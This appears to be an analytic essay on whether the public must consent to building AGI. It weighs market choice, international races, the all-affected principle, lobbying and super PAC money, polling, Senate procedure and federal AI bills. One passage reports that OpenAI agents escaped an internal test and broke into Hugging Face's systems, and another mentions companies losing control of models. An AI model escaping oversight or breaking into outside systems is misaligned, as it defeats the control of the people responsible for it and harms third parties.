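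The Townhall columnist distinguishes legitimacy from competence and adds that an economy runs on competence. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, also distinguish the two, but think people deserve a say even if it doesn't improve the result. On their view, developers who ignore the people they affect fail to treat them as equals and may come to dominate them.

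Bauke Wielinga and Stefan Buijsman cite an experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants didn't see the results as fairer when the algorithm's rules were explained to them, but they did when they could discuss and change the division, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. This suggests that people value having control even when they don't use it. But as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, the participants may have tried some alternatives and realised that the original division was best. The experiment also measured whether people felt that a procedure was fair, which doesn't establish that it was.

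### Choosing by buying

Consumers who keep paying for AI may have already consented to it. The Townhall columnist calls the free market a different form of democracy and says that AI is already being driven democratically, even if people's behaviour contradicts what they tell pollsters. Masley argues only that it is false to say nobody is asking for the data centres that run chatbots, since about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day.

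Purchases show that people want today's products, but not necessarily that they want AGI. When a student pays for help with an essay, the company may spend the money on building AGI without asking whether the student wants that. Markets also give more weight to buyers who spend more. If a firm spends $1 million on AI so that it can dismiss 20 employees, the purchase counts as demand for AI, even though the employees had no say in it.

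The market also does not reliably punish companies for risks that fall on other people. A company that sells a bad chatbot will lose customers. But if a company causes a disaster, the victims may never have been its customers, and the damage may be far more than the company could pay.

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four meanings of the phrase: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits, and sharing decisions about how to govern it. These goals can conflict. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights lets far more people use and adapt it, but leaves the public unable to reverse the release later. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, describe four tiers of public influence and place consumers on the lowest, because consumers can answer surveys and stop using a service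 but have little say in how it works.

### If somebody else will build it anyway

In September, President Trump refused to slow AI down because he thought the United States had to stay ahead of China. If rivals will build AGI whatever Americans decide, the public can't choose a world without it, and Lazar and Pascal's claim that its arrival is a choice looks naive.

Suppose American companies would build AGI in three years and Chinese companies would take five. If Americans refused to build it, they would delay AGI by two years, and it would arrive under the control of a government that no American elected. Many voters might prefer to go ahead for that reason, but they would still have a decision to make, because they could weigh that reason against the dangers. Two more years might matter a lot to people who study how to make AI safe, and very little to someone who mainly fears the Chinese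 government.

The objection that AGI will be built anyway is strongest when a single company makes it. If one of about five frontier developers stopped, the others would continue. An American law could stop all the developers in the United States, and a treaty could also stop those in other countries. When two rival countries each claim that they must build AGI because the other will, the claim is partly self-fulfilling, because what each country does depends on what it expects from the other. That doesn't make an agreement likely or easy to verify, but it means governments can influence whether AGI will be built anyway.

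Companies may also encourage people to think AGI is inevitable. In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Emilio Barkett compares two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about a tenth as long and much less hedged, but Barkett finds that both present AGI as the next stage of history and the writer's own company as the right one to bring it about. Both essays leave out slower development and different developers rather than arguing against them, and Barkett thinks this makes those alternatives harder to imagine.

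Barkett read only two essays and didn't study whether they persuaded anyone. The race could also be real even if it suits companies to talk about it. Amodei's more recent essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fits the pattern less well. According to Obsolete, he says in it that being able to slow AI down deliberately would let safety research catch up. Someone who believes that governments and companies can choose the pace already accepts part of what Lazar and Pascal say about choice.

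### Whether silence counts as consent

Congress could prohibit work on AGI and hasn't. In a free country, people may generally do what the law doesn't forbid, so elected representatives have arguably allowed the companies to go ahead. This undermines the premise that the companies are making the choice on their own authority. Himmelreich makes the related objection that calls to democratise AI duplicate existing democratic institutions.

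Lazar and Pascal describe the current choice as passive, meaning that people are making it by default. Distinguishing this from an active choice is reasonable, because a legislature that has never considered a question hasn't answered it, just as a patient who was never told about an operation hasn't agreed to it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is before Congress. If members debated it and voted it down, the companies could say that the people's representatives had considered a ban and rejected it. That would come close to the approval that Lazar and Pascal want, though legislators might vote against a ban only because they disliked its details. A law that expressly permitted the work would be clearer evidence of approval. Lovely might still object, since he asks about a referendum or a citizens' assembly. So might anyone who thinks that legislators listen mainly to donors.

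### Which public would have to agree

Lazar and Pascal write that "We, the People" must decide, borrowing a phrase from the American Constitution. But if AGI would reshape everyone's life, an American vote would leave out about 96% of the people affected.

Philosophers discuss this question using the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a right to take part in making it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to the intuition that people should have a say in what significantly affects their lives, because otherwise they are subject to forces they can't control.

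Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that the principle must include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, because who is affected depends on what is decided. Translators in Kenya may lose their work if the United States builds AGI, and patients in Brazil may miss out on a treatment if it bans AGI. Nobody knows before the vote which will happen, so both groups have a claim to take part. Since people could almost always put the same money or time to some other use, this reasoning includes nearly everyone in nearly every decision. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, quotes Goodin as saying that the principle supports giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

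Goodin accepts that this is impractical and suggests looking for the nearest workable arrangement. Eerik Lagerspetz doubts that the principle can be used to find one. People wanted to use it to draw the boundaries of an electorate, but on Goodin's reading there shouldn't be any. If all of humanity can't vote on AGI, the largest available electorate isn't necessarily the next best, because there may be practical or moral reasons against it too.

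Lagerspetz also worries about including too many people. If 1,000 people have something at stake and a million others don't, Goodin expects the million to vote more or less at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz points out that people often vote from prejudice or a wish to interfere in their neighbours' lives, so the million could outvote the thousand. This is the danger in Masley's example of the mosque. It is less of a worry with AGI, because if Lazar and Pascal are right, almost everyone has something at stake, which makes a worldwide vote on AGI much less absurd than one on a town's bus timetable.

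Even if everyone should have a say, perhaps not everyone should have an equal one. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that a vote should carry more weight the more the decision affects the voter. On jobs, a translator's vote would then count for more than that of a retired person with a good pension, but on the risk of human extinction, their votes would be closer to equal. Weighted votes are hard to reconcile with Lazar and Pascal's premise that the people govern as equals.

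A rival view, the all-subjected principle, would give a vote only to people bound by the resulting law. An American law on AGI would bind companies and residents in the United States, so Americans could make it alone. But the translator in Kenya would then have no say, and Americans would get a vote because the law binds them rather than because AGI affects them. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) concluded that even the most credible version of this principle they could find has problems.

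Goodin also considers giving outsiders protection in place of a vote. International law could require a country to compensate the foreigners it harms, or the country could limit itself to decisions about its own affairs. But a country that builds AGI can't easily keep the effects inside its borders. Compensation might work for lost wages, if someone could calculate them and make the country pay, but it would not work for a catastrophe that left nobody to compensate.

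Future people are a harder problem, because they can't vote or choose anyone to vote for them. A parliament could appoint someone to speak for their interests, but Lagerspetz points out that this would not be participation, since future people never authorised the appointment. The appointment might still lead to better decisions. The most anyone can do for future people is take their interests seriously and leave them some choices.

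Amodei has suggested an electorate larger than one country but smaller than the whole world. When Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked in September 2026 whether he would give the technology to the government, he said he feared a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. According to Obsolete, he preferred a combination of democratically elected governments. He was unsure about "handing over" the technology but thought "some kind of joint governance", which would take years, might be the right direction.

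Such a combination would include more of the people AGI affects, and each government could stop the others from misusing AGI. The combination would still leave out everyone living under an authoritarian government, including over a billion people in China. It would also put more officials between voters and decisions. A German voter who disliked what the joint body did could vote against only the German government, which might have opposed the decision.

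Lovely also objects to the timing. Amodei has written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right, joint governance that takes years would come too late to decide whether to build it. Lovely compares him to an entrepreneur who invents nuclear weapons and is merely open to letting governments have a say in their use. Amodei can reply that he has asked governments for limits and has been refused. But his proposal concerns who should oversee powerful AI once it exists. It doesn't answer Lovely's main objection that nobody has asked the public whether to build it.

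### Research, deployment and steps that nobody can undo

The case for requiring public consent is stronger for some parts of building AGI than for others. Research includes developing new methods and training models that stay inside a company. Most of it does no harm to outsiders, and a government that licenses research can use that power to suppress ideas it dislikes. It would also be hard to define which research needs a licence, because definitions of AGI vary and a company may reach it through a series of small improvements without anyone deciding to build it.

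However, consent that comes only after the research is finished may mean little, because by then investors will have spent billions of dollars and will want to sell the result. Lazar and Pascal warned in 2024 that developers expected AGI within two to five years, and that if the public waited, it might miss its chance to shape the technology. Both points suggest that a legislature should set conditions before companies make their largest investments, though neither shows that every experiment needs approval.

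The case for public control is stronger at deployment, when a company lets other people use a model, because outsiders start to bear the risks. Amodei told ABC News in June that the government should be able to block the deployment of unsafe technology "in a narrow way" (Good Morning America, *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, 2026). That power wouldn't let the public reject a safe AGI it didn't want, so Lazar and Pascal would probably consider it a guardrail. A guardrail may be enough for many deployments, because a company can withdraw a harmful model that it offers through its own servers, and a court or regulator can penalise the company afterwards.

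Some decisions about AI are irreversible, so voters can't correct them at the next election. One example is publishing the weights of a dangerous model. A company might also start a process of AI self-improvement that nobody can stop, or a government might give AI so much authority that citizens can no longer take it back.

The argument for consent is most convincing when applied to these steps. It would then require an elected body to agree before anyone exposes everyone else to a grave danger that they can't avoid and no later government could undo. Masley could accept most of that while still defending people's freedom to use chatbots. The requirement would cover very few inventions, so it also avoids the vote on every invention that the Townhall columnist fears. And it gives future people some protection, since they would inherit fewer irreversible decisions.

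Refusing permission can also do irreversible harm. If AGI would have led to a cure for cancer, the patients who die while a legislature hesitates won't benefit when it changes its mind. But the legislature can still change its mind, and the people who are still alive will then get the cure. Someone who thinks the cures are likely and the dangers remote may reasonably find that inadequate. Requiring consent prevents the companies from settling the disagreement about the risks for everyone else, though it doesn't determine who is right.

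Rivals abroad and foreigners who would have no vote remain problems for this narrower argument. It also leaves most research to the companies, which is reasonable only if outsiders can tell when research is about to become irreversible. If a company's models began to design their own successors, that point could be reached inside its data centres, before the company released a product or any official heard about it. Anyone who thinks this is likely has good reason to require permission before training starts, which is much closer to what Lazar and Pascal originally asked for.

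## The argument that elected control is a façade

Only elected officials could pass a law requiring permission before training. Some critics of the AI industry doubt that voters control those officials on this subject. They think elected control is a façade because elections, hearings and votes in Congress go ahead as usual but don't determine what happens.

In its strict form, the argument claims that policy would be the same whatever voters wanted. That could turn out to be false. Losing on AI doesn't prove that voters' control is fake, because voters lose on plenty of issues in a healthy democracy, often because they disagree with one another. Suppose 70% of voters want mandatory tests for new models and Congress requires them. If Congress would have done so with only 20% support, because the companies asked for it, voters got their way by luck. Suppose instead that Congress refuses. If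 it would have given the companies even more had voters not been paying attention, voters had some influence even though they lost.

The most useful evidence comes from cases where voters and powerful groups want different things, and from times when public opinion changed and policy had a chance to follow.

People who call democratic control a façade may mean that companies and rich people buy the policies they want. They may mean that institutions such as the Senate block what majorities want. Or they may mean that companies and officials make the real choices before the public sees them, which leaves voters to argue over details. These problems have different remedies. A cap on political donations would reduce the power of money, but it wouldn't change the Senate's rules or let voters see what goes on inside an AI company.

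### Whether the rich get what they want

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known evidence about money in politics in 2014. Gilens and his assistants had collected 1,779 questions from American surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002 that each asked whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. Gilens and Page estimated support for each change among people in the middle of the income distribution and among affluent people, at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

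The views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well on their own, but their estimated effect fell almost to zero when Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. The chance that the government would adopt a change was about 30% whether few or many middle-income people supported it. The chance was 18% when 20% of the affluent supported a change and 45% when 80% did, and interest groups made about as much difference. These results are close to what the strict façade claim predicts.

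In a 2017 reply, *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reexamined the same data and found that majorities of the middle-income and rich groups agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. This makes it hard to tell from policy decisions which group had more influence.

Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien therefore looked only at the 185 proposals on which the two majorities disagreed.

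| Who favoured the change | Proposals | Adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the middle-income majority | 78 | 20 | 26% |
| Only the rich majority | 107 | 40 | 37% |

If a group also wins when a proposal it opposed isn't adopted, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87 times, or 53% to 47%. That difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between the adoption rates in the table is harder to attribute to chance, so the rich probably have some advantage. But they don't always use it to move policy to the right. For example, a majority of the rich supported access to the abortion pill RU-486 when a majority of the middle opposed it, and the government allowed it.

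Peter Enns also disputes the finding. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, he shows that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent, because the two groups tend to rank proposals in a similar order.

Gilens and Page answered this kind of criticism by describing cases where ordinary people get what they want only because richer people want it too as "democracy by coincidence". Under the strict definition that would still be a façade, since policy would change if the rich changed their minds and middle-income people didn't. But if the rich decided everything, the government should have adopted far more of the proposals that only they favoured, and the gap was 11 percentage points.

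The argument about income also has limited bearing on AI. Affluent people in the data had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so they were more often professionals such as dentists than technology investors. The main disagreement over AI is between much of the public and some of the companies, so the finding about interest groups matters more, and Branham and colleagues did not try to overturn it. Gilens and Page estimated that business groups had nearly twice as much influence as mass-membership groups. They also found that interest groups opposed changes more often than they supported them.

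### Lobbyists and campaign money

AI companies try to influence policy. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hiring. However, the count includes anyone whose disclosures mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles even once. It includes 28 lobbyists for the American Hospital Association, most of whom presumably weren't lobbying against safety tests for frontier models.

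OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The companies' filings add up to $5.79 million, a difference that Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes to accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

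Mike Tanglis and Eileen O'Grady write that this surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. In their data, lobbying grew while Congress did nothing. That could happen either if lobbying worked or if companies hired lobbyists because they feared new laws. The companies also don't all want the same thing. Anthropic, whose lobbying counts towards the total, has asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

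Elections give a better test, because the winners are known. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
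| Backers | Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other safety advocates | The investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |

Leading the Future seems to have done better, but it mostly chose candidates who were going to win anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published shortly before the election, found that only 5% of direct spending by the AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Their largest bet in those races was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

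The most famous contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June, in which Alex Bores, who wrote the state's law on frontier AI, ran for Congress and lost. Leading the Future, a company-backed group, spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million on his behalf. Leading the Future may have removed a legislator who had acted against its interests, but it spent less than the group supporting him.

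Winning also brought a backlash. After pressure from OpenAI's employees over the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation. If the network's spending was meant to secure the loyalty of the winners, it sometimes failed. The network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation that its funders oppose.

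Money might influence legislators without changing who wins elections. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said Leading the Future was trying to "intimidate" legislators into avoiding AI safety altogether, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If a legislator decides not to write a bill after seeing what happened to Bores, election results won't show it. But Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will be more afraid of voters than of AI money. Although Haworth and Jacquez disagree about tactics, both want more regulation.

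The midterm figures, at least for these two networks, contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But donors with interests in technology also gave larger sums directly to parties and other committees. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, about half of it in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

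In the fight between the networks, the best-funded opponent of one AI company's president was another AI company's chief executive. Voters got a real choice about regulation, but people who build AI paid for much of the advertising on both sides.

### What voters want, and how much they care

Institutions can block the majority only if most people agree on what they want. Polls suggest that most people support safety rules and, less certainly, that most oppose building superintelligence.

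*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, by Labow (2026) for the polling organisation AP-NORC, describes a survey in which people could say that AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% chose too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Around eight in ten people thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control.

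Support for independent safety standards for AI companies is even higher, at 86% in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that 53% of Republicans agreed.

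Fewer people want to stop the technology. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These findings are compatible, because someone may want medical AI to keep improving and still oppose a system that far exceeds human beings. But a senator could in good faith read these polls as support for mandatory testing rather than the ban Bernie Sanders proposes.

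Wording affects all of these numbers. Safety standards seem to have no drawbacks when a pollster doesn't mention any, and respondents can call every goal important without choosing between them. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly under half of respondents rated competing with China as highly important, but the survey didn't measure how many would accept a slower American industry if it meant China caught up.

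Politicians also care whether an issue changes votes. Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions. That is a lot for a subject that barely featured in earlier elections, but the measure is generous because people are more likely to call an issue important when a pollster names it than when they have to think of one themselves. The figure also combines AI with data centres, so it may include voters who are angry about electricity bills but have no opinion on who should test frontier models.

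In October, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. That weakens electoral control even when voters care, because they can't use an election to choose a policy if they can't tell which party offers it.

### How one senator can stop a bill

On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards for developers. Companies would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was at imminent risk. Roll Call quotes Warner as saying that every member of either party he had spoken to thought Congress needed to act.

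Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill immediately if nobody objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. A single senator's objection also stopped a bill from John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, that would have required an AI "kill switch". A House bill on the same subject, with a sponsor from each party, would make developers of advanced AI maintain a way to suspend or shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

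 WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Unanimous consent is a shortcut that any one senator can block. Warner's bill did not yet have a number, and the Senate never voted on it, so nobody knows how many senators would have supported it. It would therefore be misleading to say that one senator defeated the will of the majority. Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he said that he would prefer a role for "independent judges" and that Congress shouldn't legislate hastily. He was also working on his own bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar.

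But the ordinary route is difficult too. Most bills must get through a committee, reach the floor of each chamber, win the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and avoid a presidential veto. Leaders can stop a bill by not scheduling it. Eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. CBS News reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session.

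A bill with a 70% chance of surviving each of four stages would have about a 24% chance of becoming law (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), since opponents can stop it by winning at any one stage. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, made much the same point after the midterms when he said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A group that can't elect a majority may still be able to protect a minority large enough to block a bill, and lobbying and donations are probably most useful for that purpose.

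None of this is specific to AI. In Gilens and Page's data, when 80% of the public wanted a change in policy, they got it only about 43% of the time. Some people think this bias towards inaction is a virtue, because it protects minorities and prevents laws that Congress would regret, but whom it protects also depends on what is allowed by default. When officials do nothing, an untested drug stays off the market, but companies can go on building AGI even if the public wants them to stop.

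### The federal bills in December 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each proposal would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main powers |
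|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, liability for harm that models do to third parties |
| MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval before any advanced model is released |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

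Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the federal testers at CAISI require companies to maintain meaningful human oversight of AI development, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. It would also apply before a company used a model internally, so it would cover some risks that arise before release. But most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. It has one Republican backer, Maloy, and the other two proposals have none, so all three are far from 60 votes in the Senate.

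Still, these proposals are evidence that politicians respond to something, possibly public opinion. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. None of the December proposals overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The shift may not yet have changed what Congress passes.

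### Choices made before the public sees them

Voters can influence a decision only if somebody puts it in front of them. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that their colleagues saw only one side of power because they studied who won open disputes. Bachrach and Baratz thought that powerful people also keep disputes from starting, by using values, myths and procedures to confine politics to "safe" issues. They called this nondecision-making, and it became known as the second face of power.

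The decision to pursue AGI fits the argument that elected control is a façade fairly well, because companies were raising money for it years before any legislator proposed a ban. If politicians think AGI is inevitable, they won't hold a vote on whether to have it, so the companies won't need to win one.

Secrecy has a similar effect on smaller decisions. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained in a letter to the Senate that neither the public nor legislators had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. They also said companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of models. The government can be secretive too. Semafor reported that Trump signed his June order on advanced AI in private and without notice.

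Nondecisions are hard to observe. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argued that Bachrach and Baratz had confused covert control, where somebody deliberately keeps an issue off the agenda, with a general bias in how a political system works. A lack of debate also doesn't prove hidden power, because issues can go undebated for ordinary reasons, as a ban on spreadsheets has in Congress.

A fairer test is whether somebody prevented people from raising a grievance they had. By that standard, the second face of power explained AI politics better a few years ago than it does now. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged the incident, and legislators responded with several bills, including one to develop ways of discovering and controlling such agents. Sanders and Greg Casar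 put superintelligence on the agenda. POGO cites a count of at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress.

The public can now debate whether companies should build superintelligence. But it still learns about work inside the companies largely when they choose to disclose it, which is too late for decisions that nobody can reverse.

### The states and the failure to override them

The best evidence against the façade argument is that much of the industry wants a single federal law to pre-empt, or override, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and has so far failed to get one. Pre-emption is a good test because an organised industry and a large part of the public disagree about it.

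Cruz tried to restrict state AI laws through Congress in 2025. Opposition among Republicans defeated the attempt, according to Semafor, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, Trump signed an executive order meant to block state regulation, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) noted. But a president can't repeal a state statute by executive order.

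Pre-emption of state laws then returned in the draft Great American AI Act. Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, objected to its pre-emption clause. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer, thought the draft's safety rules were the best yet proposed for federal law but concluded that pre-emption made it harmful overall. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he argued that Congress should fix the draft. By December, the leading proposals had dropped plans to override stronger state laws.

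Congress's failure to override state AI laws is difficult to explain if companies always get what they pay for. It is easier to explain if institutions are to blame, because the obstacles that stop Congress from regulating AI also stop it from overriding the states, and in this case they worked in favour of regulation.

The state laws themselves are weaker evidence of elected control than the failure of pre-emption, because some companies wanted them. OpenAI and Anthropic both support the Illinois law. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill from Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. States may be able to pass only laws that at least some large developers accept, though those laws may also be sensible.

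Florida has sued OpenAI, so states can also act against a frontier developer without waiting for Congress. Most state attorneys general are elected, which gives them a reason to bring cases that voters care about. But a judge will decide the case based on the law rather than on what Floridians want. The case shows that a Republican-run state is willing to confront an AI company even when the Republican president wants light regulation.

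Voters have also acted directly. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centre development, according to NDTV Profit. These votes affect where and how cheaply a company can build AGI, but they don't determine whether anyone builds it, since a company can build elsewhere.

The congressional results are harder to interpret. Democrats won control of Congress, and several had campaigned against data centres and technology billionaires. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, both won House seats. Miller and colleagues read the results as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. But they also mention that national conditions strongly disfavoured Republicans, and Democrats might have won most of the same seats even if nobody had mentioned AI. The results show that candidates could oppose the industry and win, but not that voters elected them for opposing it.

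### A bill that Britain has put off

Legislation is much harder to block in Britain than in the United States. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its bills, and there is no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote threshold. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee was still calling for an AI bill. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

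Removing the obstacles in Congress might therefore not produce a law. The committee could recommend a bill, but the government controls most of Parliament's time and decides whether to introduce one. Burnham may have good reasons to wait. A country with few frontier developers has limited power over them on its own, and strict rules might lead them to move elsewhere.

Calling this a façade would be an exaggeration. A manifesto contains many promises, and people who voted Labour may have cared little about this one. If they do care, they can remove the government at the next general election, which must be held by August 2029. Until then, they have less control over the timing than over who governs.

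### Which version the evidence supports

The American evidence best fits the blocking version of the argument. Majorities want safety rules and Congress hasn't passed them, but it also hasn't passed the pre-emption that much of the industry wanted. If companies could buy policy, they should have won that fight. Money still matters, because it is cheaper to help opponents stop a bill at one stage than to buy a majority at every stage.

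The strict claim that policy would be the same whatever voters wanted is probably false. State legislators have acted, and members of Congress are proposing stronger laws than they did in June. The claim is closest to true for decisions made inside companies. Voters had almost no influence over the decision to begin pursuing AGI, and they can't influence how an unreleased model is used if they don't know it exists.

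The new Congress will provide a better test than the old one. If Democratic leaders bring a strong bill to a vote and it falls short of 60 Senate votes or is vetoed, that would be further evidence of blocking. If they campaigned against the AI industry but never schedule a vote, the industry's money would become a more plausible explanation.

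## Expert knowledge and the case for rule by those who have it

Besides money, another explanation for Congress's delay is its lack of expertise. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave this explanation on CNN on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. He said Congress was "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier" to know the details of AI. Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, reports that Johnson wanted the companies to take responsibility for making their products safe. Johnson told NBC the same day that he would call the House back to vote on AI "if we had a solution".

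Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, replied that by this reasoning Congress could never pass laws on medicine, energy or aircraft. He wrote that members don't need to have studied computer science to see that companies should be able to turn off AI that goes rogue, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed*. Lieu himself studied computer science. He and the Republican Jay Obernolte led a House task force on AI that Johnson helped set up. When the task force reported in December 2024, Johnson said its work had given Congress "a better understanding" of the subject, according to the Office of Leader Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024).

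Lieu is right that legislators can regulate things they don't understand in detail. Few of them could assess a drug trial, but they passed laws requiring drug companies to run trials, and they fund the Food and Drug Administration to employ people who can assess them. The comparison with AI is imperfect because pharmacologists broadly agree on what makes a good trial, whereas AI researchers have no comparable standard for showing that a frontier model is safe.

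Johnson made a related point in saying that the companies had "no consensus" on guardrails. But if the best-informed people disagree, leaving the matter to them won't settle it, and somebody has to choose among their proposals. Several executives did agree about slowing down, but Johnson did not defer to them. According to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, he said they were free to slow down but ruled out a moratorium because of the race with China. He may be right that AI developers know no more about China than senators do. But then the decision takes several kinds of knowledge, and knowing less about AI is not enough reason for Congress to stand aside.

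President Trump presented himself as the person with the right abilities. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Common Dreams reported. Both he and Johnson appealed to the idea, much older than AI, that decisions belong to the people best equipped to make them, though neither was proposing to abolish elections.

### Dahl's case against guardians

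Robert Dahl called this idea guardianship. Plato gave it its most famous form, and Confucius held a similar view. Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, treated the bomb as probably the best case for it, because few policies are as complex and none could harm more people. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To govern well, people must understand what is good for the public, know how to bring it about, and be willing to put it ahead of their own interests.
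2. Some public questions are so complex that most citizens can't acquire the knowledge they require.
3. A minority has all three qualities, or somebody could find and train such a minority.
4. So that minority should govern.

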